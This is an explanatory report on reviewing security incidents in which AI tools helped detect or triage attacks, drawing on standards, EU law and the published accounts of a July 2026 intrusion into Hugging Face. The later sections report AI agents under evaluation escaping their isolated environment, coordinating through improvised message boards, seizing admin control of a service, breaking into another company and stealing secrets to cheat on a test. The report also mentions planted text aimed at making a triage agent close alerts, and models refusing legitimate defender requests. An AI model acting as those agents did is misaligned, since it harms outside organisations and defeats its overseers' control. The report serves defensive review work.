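# Reviewing security incidents in which an AI tool helped detect or triage the attack

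## Where AI sits in detection and triage, and what a review examines

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and accounts for attacks and responds to them. It works from telemetry, the recorded activity of those systems, and spends most of its time on alerts, which are notices from security tools that some activity may be an attack. Triage means deciding whether to close an alert, investigate it or pass it on, and how urgently. SOCs now give parts of this work to AI tools, including large language models (LLMs). After a serious attack, a post-incident review reconstructs what happened. If an AI tool helped detect or triage the attack, the review also examines what the tool did.

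The incident-response guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks law or security policy. Alerts point to events, few of which turn out to be incidents.

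### One alert from telemetry to closure

In this invented case, a payroll clerk's laptop opens an encrypted connection at 02:14 on a Tuesday to a web domain that no other machine in the company has contacted, then reconnects every ten minutes. The company firewall and sensor software on the laptop both log the traffic. A security information and event management system (SIEM) gathers logs in one place and runs detection rules on them. One rule matches the domain to a list of addresses that attackers have used to control infected machines, and the SIEM raises a medium-severity alert.

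A tier-1 analyst, who reviews new alerts first, takes the alert from the queue. It contains little more than two addresses, a time and the name of a rule, so someone has to collect context, which SOC staff call enrichment. This includes finding out what reputation services report about the domain, which machine held the internal address at 02:14, and who uses that machine. The analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to a person or team who must act on it, in this case a tier-2 analyst with wider access to internal systems.

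In the invented case, an AI tool does the enrichment. It finds a record that the clerk installed a video-calling program the day before, attributes the traffic to that program and labels the alert "benign". The analyst agrees and closes the alert at 02:21. Nineteen days later, ransomware encrypts the payroll server, and investigators trace the intrusion back to the laptop.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, 2026) describes how the researchers' LLM tool triaged a real alert. The tool pulled the network logs, checked the destination with a reputation service (17 of 95 scanning engines flagged the domain), found the internal address, matched it to a device and looked up the device's owner. It then reported a likely compromise and recommended isolating the machine. The researchers also timed themselves triaging eight real tickets by hand, which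 took between 9 and 18 minutes each. At their average of about 13 minutes, 10,000 alerts would take some 2,200 hours. Large organisations often face tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on LLM triage, so automation is appealing.

### Where an AI tool can act

AI can be used before any alert exists. An anomaly-scoring model learns from past logs what normal activity looks like and scores new activity by how far it departs from that pattern. In the payroll case, the regular ten-minute rhythm might have received a high score even without a list of bad domains. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) that such systems follow a fixed procedure and do not decide what else to look up when the evidence is thin. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed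 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. About half could imagine an LLM finding anomalies in logs, but they wanted alarms to come from a deterministic process and doubted that anyone could afford to feed a model millions of log entries a day.

An LLM can read an alert together with its context and give a verdict. Thurner and colleagues interviewed one security chief, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, who already used an LLM application to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Much of the difficulty comes from what Tsegai and colleagues call benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that organisation. A manager in the interview study had an LLM that kept flagging the nightly backups. Without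 the backup schedule, a model can mistake large encrypted transfers at night for data theft.

An assistant has a looser role. The analyst asks it what a command does or how to word a report, and decides alone. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts put to LLMs over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help with making sense of telemetry and with writing, and they made the decisions themselves.

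*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a chatbot by its having some freedom to choose its next action and interpret the result. In the field study by Banstola and colleagues, a university SOC gave its agent read-only tools, so a bad run could waste an investigation but not change any system. A human closed every ticket, but analysts reused the agent's output in their closing reports in more than 90% of cases. That figure does not show that the output was correct, and reuse at that rate means an error in the agent's draft could easily enter the official record.

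Other agents may close alerts or contain machines without waiting for a person. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to an isolated network, while also letting staff select such actions manually. The practitioners disagreed about using LLMs in this role. One analyst thought automated action was too risky. Another answered that delay is the greater risk, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. That argument is good for actions that are easy to undo, but it applies less well to isolating a critical server, which another interviewee feared.

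Finally, an LLM can help after the breach, when investigators must put weeks of logs in order. It can summarise the logs, but here too its output needs checking. In a study by Kramer and colleagues, 18 analysts worked with 50 real incidents, and summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. A review that uses AI to reconstruct an incident can therefore repeat the AI's mistakes.

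### Four outcomes, and the effect of rare attacks

A triage decision can end in four ways. The tool scores a hit if it escalates a real attack, and a miss, or false negative, if it closes one as benign. Escalating harmless activity is a false alarm, or false positive, and closing it is a correct dismissal. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool escalated, calculated as hits / (hits + misses). Precision is the share of escalated alerts that were real attacks, calculated as hits / (hits + false alarms).

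Suppose 10,000 alerts include 20 real attacks, each with one alert, and the tool flags 90% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless alerts.

| | Tool escalates | Tool closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 18 hits | 2 misses | 20 |
| Harmless activity | 499 false alarms | 9,481 correct dismissals | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Precision is 18 / 517, or about 3.5%. An analyst working through the escalated alerts will find roughly 28 false alarms for every attack, even though the tool wrongly escalates only one harmless alert in twenty. To reach 50% precision at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.18%. Overall accuracy is no guide to the tool's usefulness, because a tool that closed every alert unread would be right 99.8% of the time, compared with 95% for the tool in the table.

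The same tool has much higher precision where attacks are common. In the test set that Tsegai and colleagues built, 225 of 1,247 alerts, or 18%, came from attack activity. With 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, precision on that set would be about 80%. To compare a vendor's test result with a SOC's own experience, a reviewer needs to know what share of alerts came from attacks in each.

The result also depends on whether a review counts alerts or intrusions. Those 225 alerts belong to one four-day campaign, and 187 of them come from a single rule about web-server errors. A tool could miss dozens of them and still warn of the intrusion, or catch nearly all of them and miss the two that show the attacker gaining higher privileges.

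Published false-positive figures need similar care. *CORTEX* cites research that puts the rate near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. These figures describe the alerts that detection tools produce, whereas the 5% above is the share of harmless alerts that a triage tool wrongly escalates. The gap between the published figures may come partly from whether the sources count benign triggers as false positives. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false positives remain the leading operational problem.

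A SOC can estimate precision fairly easily because people look at the alerts the tool escalates. Recall is harder to estimate because no one may look at a closed alert again. The two misses in the table stay hidden until ransomware, an outside tip or a deliberate check of closed alerts reveals them. A review can therefore examine only the attacks that came to light, which may not be typical of those the tool missed.

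### Five points at which a signal can be lost

The warning in the payroll case could have been lost at any of five points, so it would be premature to call the case "a miss by the AI." Each point needs a different fix.

1. Never recorded. Had the laptop carried no sensor software and the firewall kept no logs, no model could have flagged the traffic. In *CISA Shares Lessons Learned from an Incident Response Engagement* (2025), CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reviewed a breach at a federal agency. Some of the agency's public-facing systems had no endpoint protection, as the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported.

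2. Recorded but not shown to the AI. The log line exists, but no rule turns it into an alert, or the agent searches the wrong machine or the wrong hour. Tsegai and colleagues ran five designs of LLM agent on the same alerts. When the agents' own searches for surrounding activity came back empty, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The loss begins here if relevant evidence lay elsewhere in the logs, even though the agent's choice of search caused it.

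3. Shown but misjudged. The tool had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. The error can run in either direction. In one university ticket a rule had flagged a possible database attack, and the agent studied by Banstola and colleagues agreed, relying on the rule's name and the sender's reputation. An analyst told it to check the traffic itself, which turned out to be a request for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

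4. Judged rightly but ranked too low. The tool marks the laptop as suspicious, but gives it a priority so low that nobody reaches it during the shift. One engineer in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues feared that a model which helps set priorities would favour frequent threats over rarer and more sophisticated ones. That was a worry about the future, not something the engineer had seen happen.

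5. Ranked rightly but not acted on. The alert sits at the top of the queue and nobody opens it, or someone opens it and closes it against the tool's advice. At the federal agency in the CISA review, the endpoint tool did raise alerts. Staff did not review them continuously.

SpecterOps' *Introducing the Funnel of Fidelity* (2019) divides security work into collection, detection, triage, investigation and remediation, so that a team can find which stage failed. After simulated attacks, the security firm's staff had often heard defenders say they had "seen" the attack when the logs had only recorded an event and no rule had looked for it. In other cases, an alert fired, but an analyst who did not know the technique marked it as a false positive. SpecterOps counts an attack as detected only if it leads to some remedial action. By that standard, a correct AI verdict that nobody acts on is still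 a failed detection, but that failure is a poor reason to replace the model.

Replacing the model can directly fix a misjudgement and may improve search or ranking, but it cannot restore a missing log or staff the night shift. Many practitioners in the interview study said the main weakness was the SOC's failure to supply the model with the right data, rather than the model itself. They may be right about their own systems, but Thurner and colleagues caution that experts in security operations are not necessarily experts in LLMs and may misattribute the causes of failures. To determine whether the model or its data was at fault, a review needs evidence of what the tool received.

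### The post-incident review and its three questions

A post-incident review is a structured look back at an incident, usually in a follow-up report or a "lessons learned" meeting. The NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues says it covers what happened, what actions people took and how effective those actions were. During live response, staff must contain the attack and restore systems while facts are still missing, so a good decision at 02:21 may look poor three weeks later. In testing before purchase, the buyer chooses the cases and usually knows the answers, but cannot see how the tool will behave with the organisation's own logs, staff and workload. Review and response can overlap, because recovery now often takes weeks or months and the guide advises teams to share many lessons as soon as they find them.

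When examining the AI tool, reviewers first check whether it flagged the activity that mattered and, if it did not, at which of the five points the warning was lost. In the payroll case, they would check whether the domain's reputation and the ten-minute rhythm ever reached the model.

Reviewers also examine whether the tool's output misled the analyst. A wrong verdict can be harmless if the analyst recognizes the error. But even a true statement can mislead if it draws attention away from something more important. The clerk really had installed a video-calling program, and reviewers need to know whether that explanation stopped the analyst from looking further. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output or its lack of an alert without enough checking, can be expected to have that effect.

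A tool escalates an alert when the estimated probability of attack exceeds a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms cause. A majority of the practitioners in the interviews wanted LLMs to be cautious and lean towards false alarms. One security chief said his worries had gone "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". A model can also be cautious about misuse. It may decline a defender's legitimate request, for instance to explain a piece of malicious code, because the request resembles one from an attacker, and this can leave the analyst with less help against the attack. A review has to record the two kinds of caution separately, because the same tool can refuse requests too readily and also close alerts too readily.

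## What laws, standards and templates tell reviewers to ask

Reviewers had standard questions long before security operations centers used LLMs to triage alerts. Many still apply when a model made the triage decision, but some assume that a person made it, and few require the evidence that would show where a warning was lost.

### The 2012 question list and its replacement

The best-known list comes from NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), the edition that the 2025 guide by Nelson and colleagues replaced. In its checklist, NIST marked a "lessons learned" meeting as mandatory after major incidents and optional after others. The meeting should take place within several days of the incident's end and include the incident handlers, management and any relevant outside parties, according to The Art of Service's *Post-Incident Activity*, a compliance summary. Fairdinkum's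 *The Post-Analysis of the Cyber Incident*, a company blog post, reproduces most of NIST's questions. In slightly shortened form, they are:

- What exactly happened, and at what times?
- How well did staff and management perform? Did they follow the documented procedures, and were those procedures adequate?
- What information did they need sooner?
- Did any of their actions hold back the recovery?
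- What would they do differently next time?
- How could they have shared information better with other organisations?
- What corrective action can prevent similar incidents?

In the invented payroll case, the question about information would lead a reviewer to the domain's reputation and the ten-minute interval between connections. The question about performance is less helpful because it covers staff, management and procedures, but not the tool that wrote "benign". A reviewer who asked only the listed questions could assess the analyst who agreed with the tool at 02:21 without opening the tool's record.

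NIST also described an "objective assessment" of each incident. Reviewers check which early signs of the attack the organisation recorded, whether the incident caused damage before it was detected, whether the team found the actual cause, and whether the incident repeated an earlier one. They also measure the difference between the first and final assessments of impact. This comparison also works well for AI triage, because the difference is the same whether a person or a model made the first assessment. For the payroll laptop, the first assessment was "benign" and the final one was that a server had been encrypted. The comparison does not show whether the person, the model or the logs were at fault.

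Nelson and colleagues dropped the list in 2025, explaining that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication to keep up. They arranged the new guide around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a catalogue of security outcomes such as "incidents are contained", and gave recommendations, considerations or notes for many of these outcomes. The nearest equivalent to the old list is a note about follow-up reports and meetings, and notes only supply additional information. They do recommend preparing an after-action report that covers the incident, the response and recovery, and the lessons learned.

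Other recommendations in the guide are relevant to AI triage without mentioning it. Organisations should look for "underlying or systemic root causes", which could include a tool that never received the right data. They should also base triage and escalation on risk factors such as how critical the affected machine is and how far the attack has progressed. A reviewer can check whether the AI tool had this information when it set a priority. Nelson and colleagues list AI, alongside privacy and safety, among the risks that should inform decisions about an incident, but they include no questions about AI as a tool that responders use.

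A good argument for the change is that a fixed list from 2012 could hardly anticipate an agent that chooses its own searches. But the new guide is less useful than the old one to a small team that needs a meeting agenda, and the old questions are still in use. Palo Alto Networks' *NIST - Lessons Learned* documents a playbook (an automated sequence of response steps) that can email questions based on the 2012 guide to a chosen address.

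### Review duties in EU law

Guidance from NIST is voluntary for private organisations. In the European Union, some reviews are a legal duty. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms such as banks, insurers and investment firms, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains in its official summary. Article 13 of the Act, which EUR-Lex publishes in full, obliges these firms to hold a review after a major incident involving information and communication technology (ICT) disrupts their core activities. They must analyse the causes and identify improvements. They must also determine whether staff followed the established procedures and whether their actions were effective, including:

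- how promptly they responded to security alerts and determined the incident's impact and severity;
- the quality and speed of forensic analysis, where the firm considers such analysis appropriate;
- how effectively they escalated the incident within the firm;
- how effectively they communicated inside and outside it.

Suppose the payroll laptop belonged to a bank. The analyst closed the alert seven minutes after the first connection, so a review that measured only response speed would record a success. But the second half of the same item covers how long the bank took to determine that the incident was serious, which was nineteen days, so a reviewer needs both times. Escalation also failed, and the escalation item applies whether the analyst or the model stopped the alert from going further.

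Article 13 sets a fairly high threshold for its review. If an attacker copied the payroll records but left everything running, the attack might not have disrupted core activities, and the firm might not have to conduct this review. Article 17 is broader and requires firms to record all ICT-related incidents and have procedures to ensure that staff identify, document and address the root causes. Some small firms follow a simpler regime under Article 16, but they must still use relevant conclusions from post-incident analysis in their risk assessment.

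Under Article 28 of DORA, a financial firm that uses outside ICT services remains fully responsible for its own obligations. A bank that subscribes to an AI triage service would still have to explain why nobody escalated an alert, even if the vendor held the only record of what the model received.

The second legal text is the European Commission's implementing regulation under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive. It applies to several kinds of digital company, including managed security service providers, which monitor and respond to attacks for customers, so it covers many SOCs that use AI on other companies' alerts. Under the regulation's annex, also on EUR-Lex, these companies must review incidents "where appropriate" after recovery. The reviews must identify the root cause where possible, document lessons and help improve detection and response. At planned intervals, the companies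 must also check whether their incidents led to reviews.

The NIS2 regulation is less specific than DORA about what a review must determine, but its rules on daily operations are more useful to reviewers. Companies must assess suspicious events against criteria set in advance, and reassess them when new information arrives or after analysing information they already had. In the payroll case, if a reputation service added the domain to its list of malicious addresses five days after the analyst closed the alert, the company should have reassessed the alert then, two weeks before the ransomware. A review can check whether the SOC had any process for reassessing closed alerts.

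The same annex also requires a company's contracts with its suppliers to include, where appropriate, a right to audit or to receive audit reports. A SOC that secured this right before an incident may find it easier to learn what a vendor's model did.

Neither review duty mentions AI or requires the reviewer to distinguish a missing log from a wrong decision by the model. Both laws require the review to cover the outcome of the triage decision, so a company must include that decision even if software made it.

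### Two ways of writing a rule about errors

Under the NIS2 regulation, companies must monitor their systems in a way that "minimises false positives and false negatives". Nelson and colleagues recommend tuning monitoring technology until both kinds of error fall to "acceptable levels". These wordings lead to different reviews, because a company can reduce errors to an acceptable level without minimising them.

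An organisation usually cannot minimise both kinds of error just by moving the threshold. A lower threshold turns some misses into hits and some correct dismissals into false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, a threshold low enough to catch the 2 missed attacks might add hundreds of false alarms to the 499. Better logs or a better model could reduce both errors together. But a reviewer who reads the NIS2 wording literally could fault any threshold after the fact, since one of the two counts could always have been lower.

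"Acceptable levels" gives a reviewer a standard if the organisation wrote the levels down before the incident. If it had accepted a miss rate of 10%, one missed attack does not show that the tool exceeded that limit, though it may show that the limit was wrong. If nobody chose a level, reviewers will end up choosing one after seeing the damage. The NIS2 regulation helps because it requires companies to set alarm thresholds where appropriate and to make sure that alarms get a timely and qualified response.

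### AI as the defender's tool and AI as the target

Of the texts compared here, EC-Council's *Incident Response Template (AI-Aware IR Framework)* has the most direct questions about a defender's AI. EC-Council trains and certifies security professionals. Its template is a fourteen-part form that a team completes during and after an incident. In Part 9, the team first states whether AI was involved in detection or response. If it was, the team records whether the AI detected the activity, set priorities or recommended a response. The team then records whether the AI was accurate, whether there were false positives or negatives, and whether there were signs of adversarial manipulation. Finally, it lists adjustments such as tuning the model, changing a threshold or adding a validation step.

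Other parts of the form cover some of the context. Part 6 separates automated actions, actions an analyst approved and decisions someone escalated. Part 5 has separate entries for what the team has confirmed, what it suspects and what it does not know. Part 11 covers missed signals and any over- or under-reaction.

A team could complete Part 9 for the payroll case in a few minutes and learn little from it. The question "Was AI accurate?" has at least two answers, because the tool was right about the video-calling program but wrong that it explained the traffic. An entry of "one false negative" would not show at which of the five points the warning was lost. The form has no entry for the evidence the model received, the version that was running, what the analyst checked before agreeing, or refusals.

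The adjustments suggested in Part 9 also focus on the model rather than its data. A careful team can still record the right fix in Part 12, which has an entry for new logging or telemetry, but nothing in Part 9 directs the team to that entry.

The question about manipulation concerns AI both as a defender's tool and as an attacker's target, two subjects that guidance often treats separately. NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its preliminary draft of December 2025 covers protecting AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI, all within a general plan for managing risk. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, wrote its incident response framework mainly for cases in which an attacker targets the AI system, for example by corrupting a model's data or hiding instructions in text that the model reads.

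Attackers can target the triage agent itself. It reads file names, web requests and emails that they may have written, so an attacker could try to plant text that causes it to close an alert. Reviewers need to rule this out before treating a wrong verdict as an ordinary mistake. Guidance on attacks against AI is useful for that part of the review, but it helps less when the tool reached the wrong conclusion without being attacked.

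### Learning without fault and answering to a regulator

An organisation may review an incident to learn from it, or to show a regulator or the public that it has dealt with the causes. Both purposes require many of the same facts, but people may answer questions differently depending on who will read the answers.

Open Exam Prep's *Post-Incident Lessons Learned and Metrics*, a study guide for a security certificate, gives the usual argument for a blameless review, which is that blame makes people less honest and hides weaknesses in the system. The argument is plausible for AI triage, though the study guide is not evidence that blameless reviews work better. The payroll analyst may have read the word "benign" and closed the alert without looking further. If the analyst could be fired for admitting this, they will probably tell the reviewers that they checked the traffic independently. The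 reviewers would then record two separate errors, one by the tool and one by the analyst, and miss that the tool's error caused the analyst's.

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 puts the no-fault approach into law. It provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board to examine significant incidents and recommend improvements, and bars the board's reports from apportioning blame. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security established in 2022, was also advisory and had no power to punish. In its 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, the US board nevertheless called the attack preventable and criticised the company's security culture. A review can therefore damage a company's reputation even without a penalty. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members during their inquiry into Chinese intrusions at telecommunications companies.

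Accountability matters because customers and employees whose data was stolen in a missed attack take no part in the firm's internal meetings. A firm that answers only to itself can write down a lesson and then do nothing about it. DORA gives authorities some means of checking. Firms must report major incidents to them, and all but the smallest must tell them, on request, what they changed after a review. Senior ICT staff must also report lessons and recommendations to the firm's management body at least once a year. CMS's *Cyber Space* (2025), a law firm's guide for insurers, stresses that directors and management bodies are ultimately responsible for ICT risk. A board with that responsibility would find it difficult to accept "the AI missed it" as a full explanation.

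Reporting can also show patterns across firms. On 3 June 2026 the EU's three financial supervisors released their first annual overview of major incidents reported under DORA. In EIOPA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* (2026), they describe ICT risks as increasingly borderless and interconnected, and urge firms to strengthen their security in view of highly capable AI tools. If several banks bought the same triage product and it missed the same kind of attack at each, a supervisor could notice a pattern that no single bank would see, but only if the banks' reports identified the product and what it did.

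DORA requires the review to determine whether staff followed the established procedures. Suppose the bank's procedure told analysts to accept any "benign" verdict the tool gave with high confidence. The payroll analyst complied, and the attack succeeded. A review that checked only compliance would clear the analyst and leave the faulty procedure in place. Reviewers would find the problem if they also asked the 2012 NIST question about whether the procedures were adequate, or applied DORA's own test of whether the actions were effective.

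An organisation can serve both purposes by preparing one factual timeline for everyone and sharing staff interviews only with the team that is trying to learn from the incident. Nelson and colleagues recommend restricting access to incident records, which may identify people who acted inappropriately. Whether a firm can withhold interviews from a regulator or a court depends on the applicable law, so it should not promise staff confidentiality it cannot guarantee. A no-fault review can still hold someone responsible for the next step. EC-Council's template, for example, has an owner and a due date for each improvement.

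### Questions for a review, and the records they need

These texts show what lawmakers, standards bodies and trainers want reviewers to ask, but not whether SOCs that ask these questions go on to miss fewer attacks. Finding that out would require comparing the later results of teams that did and did not use the questions.

The table lists questions about an AI tool, based on the laws, standards and templates. Questions marked "adapted" come from a source that covers the same matter in more general terms. Those marked "derived" fill gaps in the sources, mostly about what the model received, how its output affected the analyst, and refusals. Reviewers can answer several of the questions only if the SOC was already keeping the necessary records before the incident.

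| Review question | Record needed | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed signals** | | |
| Which early signs of the attack did the organisation record? | Logs from the affected systems and a list of systems without sensors | NIST |
| Which of those signs reached the AI tool? | The alert as the tool received it, with its searches and their results | Derived |
| What information did the tool or analyst need sooner? | A timeline of when each piece of evidence became available | Adapted from the 2012 list in Fairdinkum |
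| How long did the team take to respond, and how long to recognise the severity? | Times of the alert, the verdict, the first action and each change in severity | Adapted from DORA |
| Did the warning reach someone who could act on it? | Ticket history, queue position, notifications and staff rota | Adapted from DORA |
| Did anyone reassess the closed alert when new information arrived? | Dates of closure, new threat information and any reopening | Adapted from the NIS2 regulation |
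| **Misleading outputs** | | |
| Did the AI detect, rank, explain or close the alert? | Tool settings and a log showing who or what took each step | Adapted from EC-Council |
| Was the verdict reasonable on the evidence the tool had? | The original input and output, and the model version | Derived |
| Which statements in the output were confirmed facts, and which were guesses? | The full output, matched to the supporting evidence | Adapted from EC-Council |
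| Did an attacker manipulate the tool? | All outside text that the tool read, and any changes to its instructions | EC-Council |
| What did the analyst check before accepting or rejecting the verdict? | The analyst's searches, notes and time on the case, and an interview | Derived |
| **Caution** | | |
| Were misses and false alarms within the levels the organisation had accepted? | Written limits, error counts and a sample of closed alerts | Adapted from Nelson and colleagues |
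| Would another threshold have escalated this alert, and how many others with it? | The threshold in force and the scores of all alerts in the same period | Derived |
| Did the team over- or under-react to the tool's output? | Actions taken, their effects and what the team knew at the time | Adapted from EC-Council |
| Which actions did automation take without approval, and how easily could staff reverse them? | Action log, approvals and the time needed to undo each action | Adapted from EC-Council |
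| Did the model refuse a legitimate request, and did that delay the response? | The request, the refusal and the time until the analyst found another way | Derived |

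## Published incident reviews: what they found about the AI tool

Few organisations publish a full review of a security incident, and fewer describe what their triage tool did. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets, is an exception. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face published two accounts of the intrusion, and OpenAI published one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) added an outside view on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI.

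The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some agents reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. Hugging Face's security team faced a real intrusion and did not know who the attacker was.

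### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits AI with the detection. The company's anomaly-detection system uses LLMs to triage security telemetry, and correlating several signals revealed the compromise. Correlating signals means linking events that look minor on their own but belong to the same activity, such as an odd request on one server and an unfamiliar login on another.

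The disclosure does not give the time of the first signal or separate the LLM's part in the correlation from that of ordinary rules or staff. Hugging Face's list of fixes includes better alerting, so that a high-severity signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week". This suggests that slow paging was part of the problem, since the attack took place over a weekend and the company would probably not list this fix if its alerts had already worked that way.

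The second account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July and contains a detailed technical timeline. The IT firm noze summarised it in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. In noze's reading, several layers of the defence produced signals, including the SIEM and a tool that monitors running programs, but the alerts' criticality ratings stayed too low and the signals were never combined to show the whole attack while it was running.

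This partly contradicts the 16 July disclosure, according to which correlation found the attack. Both accounts could be true if the signals weren't linked, by the system or a person, until late in the weekend. Some passages from the timeline fit that explanation. In one of the long extracts skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face describes having to correlate thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes.

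The remedy depends on whether the LLM scored the events too low or the paging rules left a correctly scored alert in a queue until Monday. "Criticality" in noze's summary could refer to either.

The published times put an upper limit on the paging delay. According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and first ran their own commands there at 16:07. The last attacker action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, and noze places it after the security team had cut network access. That action came about 57 and a half hours after the agents first obtained data and 46 hours after their first command. This period includes any delay in paging, but also the time responders needed to understand and stop the attack. To separate the two, a reviewer needs to know when the first relevant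 alert fired and when a person opened it.

Even the length of the intrusion is a poor measure of the defence. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, all stopped at about 01:30 UTC on Sunday. They think an outside process probably ended those runs. Activity had already fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on Monday, so the company's response ended the attack but does not explain the whole decline.

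### Rebuilding the attack with another model

To work out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face's staff first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and code. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. They ran it on their own machines, which also kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house.

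By 16 July the team had used LLM agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The later timeline covers about 17,600 attacker actions, which the team grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The agents helped put the actions in order, decode the attacker's scrambled messages and list the exposed credentials. They also separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

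That estimate is plausible, but Hugging Face could not test it against a manual reconstruction, which it calls "impractical" in a passage that appears in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. A fast reconstruction may still contain errors of the kind that Kramer and colleagues found in AI-written summaries, and the disclosure of 16 July contains no error rate for the AI's reconstruction.

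According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the attacker had taken. The team recovered four times as many after reproducing the key that the attacker had used to scramble the data. Neither an analyst nor a triage model could have read this evidence directly in the logs, so it would be unfair to say that the triage tool had seen it and misjudged it.

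Counting all 17,600 actions as chances for the tool to raise an alarm would also mislead a reviewer, because it would judge the tool on evidence it never had. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions largely from the agents' logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and it obtained those logs only while it was stopping the attack. By noze's daily counts, 4,914 of the actions, or about 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the first confirmed leak from a production machine. Much of that activity was on other organisations' systems, where Hugging Face had no sensors.

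### OpenAI's alerts, in order

OpenAI's technical report covers the same weeks from the other end. OpenAI was the source of the attack, but its security staff were also defenders, since the agents were breaking into parts of its own research network. The report refers to a "cybersecurity monitoring tool" without saying whether the tool uses AI. The early chronology is therefore evidence about what people do with a tool's alert, whatever kind of tool raised it. The main events were:

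- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging notes with other agents on an improvised message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** The monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for open connections, inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a shared internal service, Artifactory, as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.
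- **5 July.** The agents' heavy use had brought Artifactory down late the night before, and monitoring raised another alert. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and the team set up a rebuilt version.
- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents reached the internet again the next day and set up a new message board.
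- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI mentions no alert of its own from these days.
- **19 July.** At 12:03 UTC the monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity linked to Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which showed both sides that they were probably investigating the same incident.

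On 27 June, the tool flagged the activity and the responders traced it to its source. OpenAI does not say why the staff then let the run continue. They may have seen the activity as innocent because agents in a hacking test will do things that look like hacking. As with the video-calling program in the payroll case, that explanation was true but incomplete. It did not account for agents using a shared service to reach other parts of the network.

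The record does not show that stopping the run in June would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI interrupted evaluations in early July, and Wijk and colleagues note that the replacement of Artifactory wiped the earlier message board. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on 7 July or later. Stopping one run would probably have achieved little unless somebody had also asked why the agents were cooperating and whether agents in the next run would do the same.

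That question should have been easier to ask by 5 July, because responders had identified the message board eight days earlier. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the board or see why communication between the agents mattered. The team repaired the service without those leaders understanding how the agents had been using it. A reviewer who looked only at the 5 July alert could conclude that the response was quick and competent, but comparing the two alerts shows the failure.

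The response on 19 July was faster, but five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs. During that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI says the runs ended shortly after it investigated the alert. That may fairly describe how the responders experienced the afternoon, but five and a half hours is a long time when an attacker works at machine speed.

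All three dates fell on a weekend (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July). OpenAI does not discuss weekend staffing, and three alerts are too few to establish a pattern. A reviewer inside the company would still want to check the rota, especially because the Hugging Face intrusion also began on a Saturday.

### What OpenAI tested afterwards

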